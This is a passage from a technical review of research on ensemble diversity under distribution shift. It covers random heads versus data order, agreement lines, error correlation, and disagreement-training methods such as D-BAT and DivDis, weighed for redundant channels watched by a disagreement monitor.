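They tuned the models in two ways. Linear probing freezes the foundation model and trains only a new output layer, or head, which turns the model's features into answers. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the parameters, usually in small steps. The image model was a version of CLIP, and the language models included GPT-2, OPT and BERT. Within each set of runs, they varied one thing:

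- **Random heads.** Each run starts with different random weights in the output layer.
- **Data order.** Each run sees the same examples in a different order.
- **Data subsets.** Each run trains on its own random 10% of the examples.

They also stopped the runs at different points, because fitting a line requires networks with a range of accuracies.

All three sources of diversity produced agreement points that formed a line, but only random heads reliably produced one that matched the accuracy line. With shuffled data or subsets, the agreement line was close to the diagonal, meaning that the models agreed almost as often after the shift as before it, even though their accuracy had fallen.

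The table shows how this affects the ALine estimators, which use the agreement line in place of the accuracy line. Errors are percentages of the true value, so an estimate of 82% when the true accuracy is 60% is an error of about 37%. In SQuAD-Shifts, models answer questions about a passage. They were trained on Wikipedia text and tested on Amazon reviews or Reddit comments. In SNLI, models classify whether one sentence follows from another.

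| Model and shifted data | Random heads | Data order | Data subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, linear probing, CIFAR-10C | 14.64% | 37.01% | 35.85% |
| CLIP, full fine-tuning, CIFAR-10C | 29.37% | 69.98% | 33.57% |
| GPT-2, full fine-tuning, SQuAD-Shifts Amazon | 6.34% | 10.30% | 16.21% |
| GPT-2, full fine-tuning, SQuAD-Shifts Reddit | 3.48% | 9.59% | 13.94% |
| OPT, full fine-tuning, SQuAD-Shifts Reddit | 5.43% | 8.70% | 9.65% |
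| BERT, full fine-tuning, SQuAD-Shifts Reddit | 8.62% | 9.16% | 18.64% |
| OPT, full fine-tuning, SNLI | 11.70% | 15.40% | 15.50% |
| GPT-2, linear probing, SNLI | 5.9% | 6.7% | 5.3% |

The comparison between random heads and data order is cleaner, because the subset runs saw only a tenth of the data, which may explain part of their larger errors.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Jiang and colleagues, who found that networks trained on different samples disagreed more than networks that differed only in their starting parameters. Jiang and colleagues compared how often networks disagree on ID data, while the agreement line shows how much their disagreement changes after a shift. A pair trained on different subsets can disagree fairly often on ID data and only slightly more often after the shift.

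### Why shuffled data leave the channels alike

Saxena and colleagues suggest that lightly tuned copies stay close to their shared pretrained weights and so fall back on the same pretrained behaviour when the data change. They have no proof that random heads should prevent this, but the way training works in linear probing suggests why random heads might.

A head is a set of weights on the frozen features. Training changes these weights quickly along directions in which the training features vary a lot, and slowly along the others. After a short run, the head combines what it has learned with what remains of its starting weights. If every head starts from the same weights, that remainder is the same in all of them, and shuffling the data barely changes the learned part.

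Suppose a shift makes the features vary along the directions that training neglected. Heads with the same remainder will change their answers in the same way, so they will still agree, and the linear theory predicts that their similarity score will rise. It predicts that the score will fall for heads with different remainders, because their answers will change in different ways.

An example with invented figures shows what an agreement line near the diagonal means for a redundant system. Take two channels that choose between two classes and have the same error rate, e. The identity for the disagreement rate, D, and the definition of error correlation, κ, then combine into

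**κ = 1 − D / (2e(1 − e))**

Two independent channels would disagree at a rate of 2e(1 − e), so κ shows how far the actual rate falls below that. Suppose each channel is wrong on 10% of inputs before the shift and 30% afterwards. The middle column of the table shows a pair near the diagonal, and the last column shows a pair whose agreement follows an accuracy line with a slope of 1.

| | Before the shift | After: agreement near the diagonal | After: agreement follows accuracy |
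|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each channel | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Disagreement | 8% | 10% | 26% |
| Both wrong | 6% | 25% | 17% |
| Error correlation (κ) | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.38 |

For the pair near the diagonal, error triples under the shift but disagreement rises by only two points, so a monitor that tracks the disagreement rate would detect almost no change. When one channel fails, the other also fails in five cases out of six, up from three out of five before the shift. For the pair that follows the accuracy line, disagreement more than triples and the error correlation falls.

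However, channels with different random heads still get the same information, because every head reads the same frozen features. If fog removes the features that reveal a pedestrian, no head can restore them. The heads may then disagree because of the randomness left in their weights, and that disagreement could trigger an alarm, but there is little reason to expect any of them to be right. Robot models built on one frozen encoder have the same weakness. Saxena and colleagues measured the heads' agreement and accuracy but not how often they fail together, so their results do not show how often one head would be right when another is wrong.

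### How general is the advantage of random heads?

The advantage held for linear probes on CLIP across 16 combinations of learning rate and batch size. Random heads also gave matching lines when the probes had only ten labelled images per class. On GPT-2, the advantage held for three methods that tune only a small share of the parameters.

The size of the advantage varies, though. With BERT on Reddit comments, random heads beat data order by only half a percentage point. With linear probes on GPT-2, data subsets gave the best estimates on SNLI. With fully fine-tuned CLIP, the estimation error was 29% for random heads and 34% for data subsets, so neither gave a good estimate. Saxena and colleagues report that the sources generally differ less with full fine-tuning, and they suggest that the source matters less as the networks move further from their shared starting point. Networks trained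 from scratch are the extreme case because they share no pretrained starting point.

The differences largely disappeared when GPT-2 generated its answers word by word instead of marking them in the passage. This setup has no new head, so Saxena and colleagues randomised the starting weights of small trainable add-ons to the frozen network. All three sources gave matching lines. On Reddit comments, the estimation errors were 6.6% for random starting weights, 6.6% for data order and 10.1% for subsets.

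They attribute this to the large number of possible answers, which gives the networks more room to differ. The learning rate may also have contributed. It was 0.0001, 500 times the rate for the GPT-2 runs that marked answers in the passage. Rates for add-ons and for whole networks are not directly comparable, but the higher rate may have moved these networks further apart.

Even random heads fail on four of the 19 corruptions in CIFAR-10C (Gaussian, shot and speckle noise, and glass blur). Their agreement points were more scattered on these corruptions, with R² between 0.85 and 0.90, and the estimates were off by 37% to 66%. Excluding these corruptions lowers the average error for CLIP probes from about 15% to 5%. Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter, also using CLIP features, found weak agreement lines for the same four corruptions.

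### Mixing different foundation models

Starting the channels from different foundation models removes their shared weights. This could make the channels more independent but could also break the agreement line, because some pairs of models might share much more pretraining data than others.

The linear relationship held for language models. Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned 11 models from the GPT, OPT and Llama families, with 125 million to 7 billion parameters. The models' accuracies fell on one line, and so did the agreement rates of all pairs, including pairs from different families. With these mixed collections, ALine-D's accuracy estimates were off by 3.6% on both Amazon reviews and Reddit comments and by 2.9% on SNLI. Some of the other language shifts barely lowered accuracy, so they are a weaker test.

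Image models behave differently. Saxena and colleagues cite earlier work in which linear probes on CLIP and on three other pretrained models followed different lines relating accuracy before a shift to accuracy after it. Two probes on different lines can therefore be equally accurate before a shift and have very different accuracy afterwards.

Saxena and colleagues suspect that the language models stay on one line because their pretraining data are more alike. Several of the models learned from overlapping collections of web text and books, and two, Alpaca and Vicuna, are fine-tuned versions of a third, Llama 2. The team did not test this explanation, for instance by pretraining similar models on different text. The result might not hold for language models whose training data have less in common.

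Different accuracy lines are bad for estimating accuracy but can be good for redundancy. Suppose two image channels both have 90% accuracy before a shift, and afterwards one has 85% and the other 70%. On at least 15% of all inputs, the first channel must then be right and the second wrong, and a monitor can detect that disagreement. The language models lack this guarantee because they share one accuracy line.

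However, the disagreement doesn't show which channel is right, and the system loses the benefit if it relies on the wrong one. A gap in accuracy also doesn't mean that the weaker channel can ever correct the stronger one, because the weaker channel may fail on every input where the stronger one fails.

### How far can different training separate errors?

The strongest evidence for engineered diversity comes from in-distribution data. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that two networks' errors differ most when the networks are pretrained on different data. They measured the share of images on which exactly one of the two networks is right, and mostly compared networks with 74% to 78% accuracy so that differences in accuracy would not distort the results.

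This separation made combining the networks more useful. A standard ResNet-50 had 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, and ALIGN, which was trained on a huge collection of captioned images, had 75.5%. Averaging their predictions gave 83.4%. Much weaker networks also helped if their training was different enough. Combining a ResNet-50 with a version of CLIP that had 63.3% accuracy raised accuracy from the ResNet-50's 76.2% to 77.7%.

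Networks with different pretraining also specialised in different things. CLIP did better on human-made objects and ResNet-50 on nature, and each tended to be more confident on examples that only it got right. Networks with different architectures specialised less, and not in particular classes. Networks that differed only by seed hardly specialised at all.

To see whether the networks had learned different features, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues pooled the features of two networks, kept the most varied ones and trained a new classifier on them. To reach 76% accuracy, the classifier needed about 2,300 features when the two networks differed in seed, 1,400 when they differed in architecture, and 512 when they differed in pretraining data. The last pair apparently duplicated each other's features much less.

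The pairs whose errors differed most tended to differ in training objective as well as pretraining data, as ResNet-50 and CLIP do, so it isn't clear how much of the effect comes from the data alone. Only two of the 82 networks in the study were trained with a different objective on the same data, which is too few to separate the two effects.

More importantly for redundant channels, these error measurements come from ImageNet's ordinary test images. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also used Pascal VOC, another collection of photographs, but they trained new output layers for it. That experiment shows the features are useful for another task, but it doesn't test whether two finished channels still fail on different inputs when the data change.

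This specialisation suggests that pairing a ResNet with CLIP could help under subpopulation shift. If a system moved from nature photographs to street scenes, CLIP might become the stronger model, and the pair could perform better across both settings than an all-ResNet or all-CLIP system. But this requires the strengths measured on ImageNet to carry over to the new photographs, which remains untested here.

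There is some evidence on architecture from shifted data, and it is discouraging. The two networks whose errors Geirhos and colleagues found closely correlated on line drawings came from different architecture families, but both were trained on ImageNet. Varying the architecture does little good if both networks learn the same cues from the same images.

### Adapters with different augmentations

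An ensemble needs less memory if its members share one frozen network and each has its own adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to some of the network's layers. Farag, Hoxha and colleagues (2026) used this method in *ST-LoRA* to label every pixel in images of crops. In one of their networks, an adapter takes up 5.5 megabytes, compared with 432 for a full copy, which matters for a robot with limited memory.

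All the members come from a single training run. The learning rate repeatedly rises and falls, and the program saves a member at the end of each cycle. In the basic version, the members differ only in when they were saved. In a second version, each member also has its own augmentation (random flips or rotations of its training images).

Farag and colleagues compared the two versions on cauliflower images under 80 artificial shifts, measuring how well the predicted regions overlapped with the true ones and how well the confidence scores were calibrated. Separate augmentations improved both overlap and calibration with adapters, but with full copies of the network they improved calibration and reduced overlap.

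Farag and colleagues attribute the improvement to greater diversity, but the basic version used no augmentation. Flipping and rotating images can make even a single network more robust, so the improvement may have come from the augmentation itself rather than from giving members different kinds. Testing this would require a third ensemble whose members all use the same augmentation.

Augmentation increased disagreement on in-distribution data. In a separate experiment on sweet peppers, a broader set of augmentations raised the average disagreement between two adapter members from 6.9% to 10.2% of pepper pixels, and between two full copies from 8.9% to 13.6%.

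Farag and colleagues then tested ensemble members trained on sweet peppers on tomatoes in a similar greenhouse and on cauliflower photographed by drone in an open field. They measured disagreement by mutual information, the part of an ensemble's uncertainty that comes from differences between its members. Disagreement between adapters rose from peppers to tomatoes and again to cauliflower, but disagreement between full copies collapsed on cauliflower, the least familiar crop.

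They suggest that full fine-tuning can move all members away from the pretrained model in the same direction, so that they make the same confident mistakes on unfamiliar images. Adapters keep each member closer to the pretrained model, where the members can still differ. Saxena and colleagues, by contrast, blame closeness to the pretrained model for too much agreement. Both accounts can be right if members agree too much when they either stay together or move together. Members saved from one training run share much of their path, and Fort and colleagues found them less diverse than independent networks.

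The detection results complicate this explanation. The table shows how well two scores separated images of a new crop from images of peppers. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

| New crop | Score | Adapters | Full copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | Disagreement | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Tomatoes | Total uncertainty | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Cauliflower | Disagreement | 0.59 | 0.79 |
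| Cauliflower | Total uncertainty | 0.998 | 0.93 |

Disagreement between adapters detected cauliflower barely better than chance, and less well than disagreement between full copies, even though disagreement on cauliflower had reportedly risen for adapters and collapsed for full copies. The two analyses used different numbers of images and training runs, and the detection results varied widely between runs. Total uncertainty separated the crops almost perfectly, so the adapters' success on cauliflower does not seem to come from their disagreement.

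Adapters were not clearly better under artificial shifts either. Farag and colleagues compared ensembles of adapters with ensembles of full copies across five training runs, averaging results over 35 shifts of the pepper images. Full copies had a significantly lower calibration error (0.020 against 0.030), and the two did not differ significantly in how well the predicted regions matched the true ones. Adapters save a great deal of storage with a modest loss in performance, but these results are not good evidence that they make more independent channels.

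### Comparing the sources

The table shows whether each source of diversity persists under each of the three meanings of "persist". The middle column shows whether agreement follows the accuracy line, which is a weaker standard than keeping disagreement proportional to error. "No evidence" means that none of the studies discussed so far measured it.

| Source of diversity | Does disagreement grow after a shift? | Does agreement follow the accuracy line? | Do the channels still fail on different inputs? |
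|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, data order or data subset; trained from scratch | Yes | Yes, where the accuracy line is strong | No evidence |
| Architecture; trained from scratch | Yes | Yes, where the accuracy line is strong | Often not: error correlation of up to 0.79 on line drawings |
| Random heads on one foundation model | Yes | Usually, but not under some noise and blur | No evidence |
| Data order on one foundation model | Barely | Usually not; yes for generated answers | No direct evidence, but joint failures must rise if disagreement barely does |
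| Data subsets on one foundation model | Barely | Usually not; yes for generated answers | No direct evidence, but joint failures must rise if disagreement barely does |
| Adapters with separate augmentations | Mixed results on unfamiliar crops | No evidence | No evidence |
| Different pretraining, language models | Yes | Yes, for the 11 models tested | No evidence |
| Different pretraining, image models | Yes, if their accuracies move apart | Not reliably, because the models can follow different accuracy lines | Errors differ most on ID data; no evidence after a shift |

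## Does training networks to disagree make them differ where it matters?

A designer can reward disagreement directly rather than leave it as a by-product of training for accuracy. The effect depends heavily on whether the reward applies to the training examples, to slightly altered versions of them, or to unlabelled data from elsewhere.

### Rewarding different answers on the training data

The simplest method subtracts a reward for diversity from the ordinary training loss:

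**training loss = average loss of the members − λ × diversity on the training data**

The weight λ controls how much accuracy the training gives up for diversity, and a negative λ penalises diversity instead. One measure of diversity is how much averaging the members' predictions reduces the loss.

Accurate ensemble members have little room to differ on the training data. Suppose two members each give the correct class a probability of 0.98. Neither can go above 1, so they can differ substantially only if one of them gives the correct class a much lower probability. If one drops to 0.58, the ensemble's average drops from 0.98 to 0.78. But if both start at 0.5, they can move to 0.7 and 0.3 without changing the average.

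Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, trained 574 ensembles using four measures of diversity. Rewarding diversity improved 66 of 85 ensembles of small networks and harmed 12. With large networks, which are much more common in practice, it improved only 14 of 134 and harmed 82. Ensembles of three medium-sized networks trained on ImageNet reached 71.5% accuracy without the reward, 71.1% with a moderate reward and 70.2% with a strong one. Penalising diversity maintained or improved the accuracy of 115 of 155 large-network ensembles.

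Two further experiments support the explanation that confident networks have no room to differ. Rewarding diversity improved 12 of 16 ensembles of large networks trained with a squared-error loss, which does not limit the size of their outputs. When training discouraged extreme confidence, rewarding diversity still did harm, but less.

Abe and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 ensembles on CIFAR-10.1 and found the same pattern as on in-distribution data. Rewarding disagreement might have helped after the shift, when members are less accurate and less sure, but ensembles of large networks lost accuracy steeply as the reward grew.

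This result concerns the accuracy of the averaged prediction, but a designer of redundant channels cares more about whether one channel is right when another is wrong. A second analysis by Abe and colleagues bears on that question. They tested an ordinary ensemble on the ID test images where the reward had increased diversity most. The ordinary ensemble classified most of these images correctly, so much of the new disagreement came from members misclassifying images that they would otherwise have got right.

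The invented tissue classifiers each err on 5% of the old slides, disagree on 8% and fail together on 1%. Suppose the reward for disagreement makes the second classifier wrong on another 4% of slides, all of which the first gets right. Disagreement rises to 12%, but the joint failure rate stays at 1%. Comparing the classifiers now produces 50% more alarms, and every additional alarm comes from an error that the training introduced.

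Choosing diverse networks after training can also make an ensemble less accurate. Abe and colleagues assembled more than 1,000 ensembles from a pool of independently trained networks. When the member networks were equally good, ensembles with mixed architectures did slightly better than those with a single architecture. But the best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks, which differed least, and this also held on CINIC-10 and corrupted ImageNet images. A designer who wants the most accurate combined answer therefore has to accept less disagreement, which leaves less for a monitor to detect.

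### Diversity that stops at the edge of the data

Even if a diversity reward did no harm on the training data, it might have no effect elsewhere. Ross, Pan and colleagues demonstrated this in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* (2019), using points on a plane. They left gaps in the data so that two classifiers could agree on every training point and disagree everywhere in the gaps.

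Negative correlation learning, a well-known method, rewards the networks in an ensemble for making different errors on the training set. In a test with two networks, a small reward left them with identical boundaries between the classes, and a large one reduced one network to random guessing. Only a careful search for a value in between gave two accurate but different networks. Even then, their boundaries had shifted within the training data but not outside it, where differences matter under distribution shift.

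The method was just as fragile on hospital records. With 1,000 patient visits as training data, a slightly too large reward for disagreement produced one network that always predicted death and another that always predicted survival. These networks disagree on every patient and are never both wrong, but their predictions don't help tell which patients will die.

### Making networks respond to different changes

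Ross and colleagues therefore rewarded a different property, which they call local independence. It concerns how two networks' outputs change when an input changes slightly. For each network, one direction of change raises the output fastest, and this direction is called the input gradient. Two networks are locally independent if their gradients are perpendicular, because then the small change that affects one network most does not affect the other. The training loss becomes

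**training loss = sum of the members' losses + λ × sum over pairs of the average cos² θ**

where θ is the angle between two members' gradients at a training example. The penalty is largest when the gradients point in the same or exactly opposite directions, and zero when they are perpendicular. Both networks can give the same correct answer at that example, so the penalty doesn't directly trade accuracy for diversity.

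To test this under a shift, they trained small networks on the half of each dataset closest to the average example and tested them on the farthest half. The table compares local independence with networks that differ only in their random seeds, and with negative correlation learning (NCL) and amended cross-entropy (ACE), which both reward members for making different predictions on the training data. AUC measures how well a model separates the two classes, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The last two columns show the correlation between members' errors.

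| Dataset | AUC: seeds | AUC: NCL | AUC: ACE | AUC: local independence | Error correlation: seeds | Error correlation: local independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Ionosphere | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Sonar | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| SPECTF | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Electricity | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

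Ross and colleagues conclude that methods that reward networks only for making different predictions on the training data often do poorly under mild drift. Their figures support the weaker claim that these methods are unreliable. NCL did better than varying the random seed alone on two datasets and worse on two. ACE did poorly on SPECTF, but its results there varied widely between runs. Local independence clearly improved accuracy on two datasets and made little difference on the other three.

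On the distant examples, networks that differed only by seed made nearly the same errors, while locally independent networks had error correlations between 0.2 and 0.5. On random splits of the same datasets, the locally independent networks had correlations between 0.3 and 0.9, and no dataset had a higher correlation in the shifted test than on the random split. This is some of the most direct evidence that channels engineered to be diverse can still fail on different inputs after a shift, which is what a designer cares about most.

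This evidence has limits, though. Each split had its own networks, so the comparison doesn't follow one pair through a shift. Ross and colleagues also chose the strength of each method using labelled examples from the distant half, which a designer preparing for an unknown shift wouldn't have. The networks had a single hidden layer and learned from tables of numbers rather than images.

In the hospital data, local independence raised AUC from 0.684 to 0.711 and reduced the error correlation from 0.8 to 0.1 with 1,000 patient visits. With about a million visits, it gave no advantage over different seeds, and the weakest penalty performed best on the validation data. More data rule out more of the alternative explanations that a second network could use, so the networks have less room to differ. Where the networks did differ, Ross and colleagues and two intensive-care doctors found that they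 divided the predictors in a meaningful way. Blood urea nitrogen and creatinine both indicate kidney trouble, and one of the networks used creatinine in a way that ordinary training had obscured.

Perpendicular gradients don't guarantee independent errors after a shift. For linear classifiers, the gradient is the list of weights, so two classifiers with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) have perpendicular gradients. If the two features are independent and have equal variance, the similarity score ρ from the linear theory is 0 and the errors are independent. But if a shift multiplies the first feature's variance by nine, ρ rises to (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. Both classifiers give the first feature the same weight, and the second now varies too little by comparison to separate them. ρ would stay at 0 for classifiers with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), which share no feature.

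Images cause a further problem because most small changes to their pixels produce patterns that no camera would record. Two networks could have perpendicular gradients because they respond differently to these unrealistic changes, yet respond alike to every realistic one. Ross and colleagues propose restricting the gradients to the directions in which real data vary, but a designer would first have to find those directions.

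### Rewarding disagreement on unlabelled data

If the aim is disagreement away from the training data, the reward can apply there directly, because measuring disagreement requires no labels. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, do this with a method called D-BAT. They train the first network normally and then train a second one to fit the same labelled data while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled data:

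**loss of network 2 = loss on the training data + α × agreement on the unlabelled data**

With two classes, the agreement penalty on one input is −log[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂], where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the two networks give the first class. The bracketed term is the chance that two labels, one drawn at random from each network's prediction, differ. If both networks give the first class 0.9, that chance is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If the second network switches to 0.1, the chance rises to 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20.

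In their illustration, the first network recognises a crowned crane by one simple feature and also classifies a porcupine in the unlabelled data as a crane. To disagree about the porcupine, the second network must recognise cranes by other features, such as the beak and the red throat pouch.

The method assumes that at least one rule fits both the training data and the new data, which makes that rule a candidate for the second network. The first network's error on the new data therefore cannot exceed the largest disagreement that any candidate can reach with it on that data. In practice this limit may be very loose, since a flexible network can fit the training data and still give almost any answer elsewhere. Shift detectors that train critics to disagree with a deployed model use a similar idea.

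Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, proposed a related method, DivDis, which trains several heads at once on one shared network. Each head must fit the labelled data, and the training loss penalises mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled data. Mutual information measures how much one answer reveals about the other, and it is zero when the answers are independent. They chose independence rather than disagreement because a head that always gives the opposite answer to another relies on the same features. A further term keeps each head from giving all the unlabelled data the same label.

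### A case with one valid cue and one shortcut

An example from Lee and colleagues shows how the two methods differ. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A network can then classify the photographs perfectly by either background or animal. Suppose the first network or head learns the background rule because it is simpler. Whether the second learns the animal rule depends on the unlabelled photographs. The table shows three possible sets of unlabelled photographs, each with equal numbers of cows and camels.

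| Unlabelled photographs | Background rule is right on | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on sand, camels on grass | 0% | Favours the animal rule, which always disagrees with the background rule | Penalises the animal rule, because each answer reveals the other |
| Both animals equally often on both backgrounds | 50% | Also rewards disagreement on the half where both rules are right | Favours the animal rule, whose answers are independent of the background rule's |
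| Cows on grass, camels on sand | 100% | Cannot separate the rules | Cannot separate the rules |

In the second row, D-BAT's goal of making the networks disagree conflicts with its goal of fitting the training data. A cow on grass looks like the training photographs, so the second network could disagree with the first only by calling the cow a camel.

When either method succeeds, the result is nearly ideal for a redundant system. On the balanced photographs, the background channel is wrong on 50% and the animal channel on none. They disagree on exactly the photographs where the background channel is wrong, so comparing them detects every error. The system still has to determine which channel is right. DivDis does this by selecting the inputs on which the heads differ most and having them labeled. Here, labeling one photograph of a cow in the desert would be enough.

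Lee and colleagues report that DivDis raised accuracy in the worst-performing group by more than 15% on Waterbirds, a dataset where the background is a misleading cue to the type of bird. On tasks where the misleading cue always matched the training labels, DivDis did better with four labels from the new data than two fine-tuning methods did with 128.

### The choice of unlabelled data

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, tested how much these successes depend on the unlabelled data. They joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck. In the training images, 0 always came with a car and 1 with a truck, so the digit was a perfect shortcut. They varied the share of unlabelled images in which the digit matched the vehicle, and tested on balanced images. In every experiment they scored each method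 only by its best network or head, which assumes that the best one can always be identified.

Consistent with the table above, D-BAT did best when the digit never matched the vehicle, and DivDis did best when it matched half the time. Each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy outside its best setting. Changing the weight on the diversity term or adding more networks did not make up for the loss.

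This is a serious problem for designers, because the share of unlabelled data on which a shortcut still works is hard to know without labels. Benoit and colleagues suggest estimating this share and combining the two penalties accordingly, but did not test a method that does so.

### Disagreement alone does not lead to the right answer

Many pairs of networks disagree even though neither has learned anything useful. Benoit and colleagues prove that for n new inputs and two classes, there can be 2n − 1 classifiers that all fit the training data, where any two agree on at most half of the new inputs and none is right on more than half.

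For example, suppose the correct answer to two new inputs is "cow" both times, and three classifiers answer cow–camel, camel–cow and camel–camel. Any two of them agree on at most one input, so they are as diverse as the theorem requires. Yet two of them get only one input right, and the third gets both wrong. Diversity can produce a correct network only if something else guides training towards sensible rules, and in practice that depends on the network's architecture and pretraining.

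Benoit and colleagues repeated the training with different architectures and pretraining methods. One dataset was a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird during training. The other was Office-Home, where networks learn everyday objects from product pictures and clip art and then classify real photographs. Replacing the best model with the second-best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points. No model was best on both datasets, and accuracy on ImageNet did not predict which models would do well.

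The right architecture also depends on the unlabelled data. A further test with D-BAT kept the training images fixed and used two different sets of unlabelled images. One set contradicted the shortcut that the first architecture tends to learn and made the second architecture's shortcut uninformative, and the other set did the reverse.

| Unlabelled images contradict the shortcut of | Accuracy of a simple fully connected network | Accuracy of a convolutional network |
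|---|---|---|
| The fully connected network | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The convolutional network | 55.4% | 77.0% |

With two classes, 55% is barely better than guessing. D-BAT works when the unlabelled data contradict the shortcut the first network learned, and another first network may learn a different shortcut.

Training more networks didn't help, even though a larger collection has more chances to include a good rule. On Waterbirds, the best D-BAT network had 57.1% accuracy in its worst group with two, three, four or five networks. For DivDis, the figure stayed between 48% and 52%. With as many as 64 heads, DivDis became worse.

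These tests are deliberately hard, with shortcuts that never fail in training, but counting only the best network makes the methods look better than they would in use. The tests measure whether any channel gets the right answer, which limits how well a redundant system can recover from a failure, but not how often the channels disagree when all of them are wrong. A pair that fails this test could therefore still give a useful alarm.

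### Using hard training examples instead

In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) reward disagreement on hard training examples, so they don't have to choose unlabelled data. Each example's weight is the ensemble's loss on it, divided by the square of the average loss in the current batch. An example with twice the average loss gets a weight of 4/2² = 1 early in training, when the average might be 2, and 1/0.5² = 4 later, when the average might be 0.5. The reward therefore grows as the networks become accurate enough that their errors indicate which examples are hard.

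This partly addresses the objection of Abe and colleagues, because the method now mostly rewards disagreement on examples that the ensemble gets wrong or is unsure about. To save computation, the method compares only one random pair of members per batch and trains only the last two layers of a large pretrained vision transformer.

An ensemble of five networks trained with a reward for disagreement had 48.7% accuracy on ImageNet-R, which consists of art and other renditions of ImageNet objects. A single network had 44.7%, and an ensemble of five networks with varied training settings had 46.5%. With 50 networks, the gap between the two kinds of ensemble grew to more than five points. But the reward may not explain the whole gain. Rubinstein and colleagues found that training random pairs of networks sometimes increased diversity and accuracy even without it.

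They also used disagreement to detect out-of-distribution images. To compute their score, they take the highest probability any member gives to each class and add these up. The total is roughly the number of different answers the members give. The reward's strength matters a great deal here, as two versions of the ensemble show.

| | Tuned to detect unknown objects | Tuned to detect damaged images |
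|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs | 82.9% | 1.0% |
| Different answers from five networks, ordinary photographs | 1.36 | 5.00 |
| Different answers from five networks, OOD images | 4.68 and 4.11 (two collections) | 5.00 (light and severe damage) |
| Detection score (AUC), OOD images | 0.977 and 0.941 | 0.681 and 0.894 |

The first version loses less than three points of accuracy, and its members disagree far more on unknown objects than on ordinary photographs. But its detection scores are only slightly better than the 0.969 and 0.923 that networks with varied training settings achieved using their averaged confidence. The second version has the best detection scores for damaged images, but it can no longer classify anything. Its five members give five different answers to every kind of image, so a monitor that compared only their answers would raise an alarm constantly.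 Only the probabilities behind the answers still distinguish damaged images from ordinary ones.

### Does trained disagreement carry over to other shifts?

A designer rarely has data from the shift that will eventually occur, so rewarding disagreement on the available data has to produce disagreement on other shifts too. Rubinstein and colleagues provide a direct test. They trained a version of D-BAT to disagree on ImageNet-R and measured disagreement on other images. On lightly damaged photographs, the five D-BAT networks gave an average of 1.04 different answers per image, compared with 1.09 for networks that differed only by seed. On severely damaged photographs, the D-BAT networks averaged 1.15, so all five gave the same answer on at least 85% of images.

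Accuracy on the severely damaged images was only about 40%. If the same networks produced both figures, all five gave the same wrong answer on more than four images in ten. The reward barely helped even on the shift it covered. The best of the five networks had 44.3% accuracy on ImageNet-R, slightly below the single network's 44.7%. However, these networks shared a frozen pretrained model and differed only in their last two layers, which left the reward little to change. Networks trained separately from start to finish might have diverged more.

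Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result on satellite images in *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*. They used spiking networks, which process information as pulses. They attached five heads to each frozen network and blurred about 30% of the training images. The heads learned to classify the clear images correctly and to disagree with one another on the blurred ones.

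Blur was chosen because separately trained networks already disagree about blurred images. The part of an ensemble's uncertainty that comes from disagreement rose from 0.023 on clear images to between 0.26 and 0.29 on strongly blurred ones. Blur also preserves the rough layout of a scene, unlike heavy noise.

For transformer networks, the table shows how well disagreement separated the familiar satellite images from four other collections. The Global-Near collection contains types of land similar to those in the training data, and Global-Far contains types with no direct counterpart there. Both versions with heads use three networks with five heads each.

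| New images | Five separate networks | Heads without the reward | Heads trained to disagree on blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCM | 0.952 | 0.933 | 0.960 |
| AID | 0.956 | 0.944 | 0.965 |
| Global-Near | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.925 |
| Global-Far | 0.937 | 0.920 | 0.945 |

The disagreement reward improved detection on all four collections, none of which the heads had seen in training, and accuracy on familiar images fell by only 0.1 points. The two versions with heads differ only in this reward, so the improvement is easier to attribute to it than in Farag and colleagues' comparison of augmented adapters. The heads also beat five separate networks with about 38% fewer parameters.

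With a convolutional architecture, the improvement was smaller, between 0.004 and 0.013. Training for disagreement was least dependable on Global-Near, the shift closest to the training data, where the reward could even make detection worse at a fixed alarm threshold. When Anumasa and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, the heads trained to disagree missed 39.5% of the new ones, compared with 36.0% for heads without the reward and 31.2% for five separate networks.

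Trained disagreement can carry over to new shifts, but success on one shift is weak evidence of success on another. The disagreement produced by blurring extended to unfamiliar landscapes, whereas disagreement about artworks did not extend to damaged photographs. Better detection also does not show that the heads fail on different inputs, and Anumasa and colleagues did not measure whether they do. To find out, a designer would need to count how often the channels give the same wrong answer on labelled data from a shift not used in training or tuning.

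## When do channels fail together without disagreeing?

When every channel gives the same wrong answer, comparing them gives no warning. Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s, when many hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. Their explanation of why they don't also applies to neural networks, and it shows how a shift can raise error while lowering disagreement.

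### Some inputs are hard for every channel

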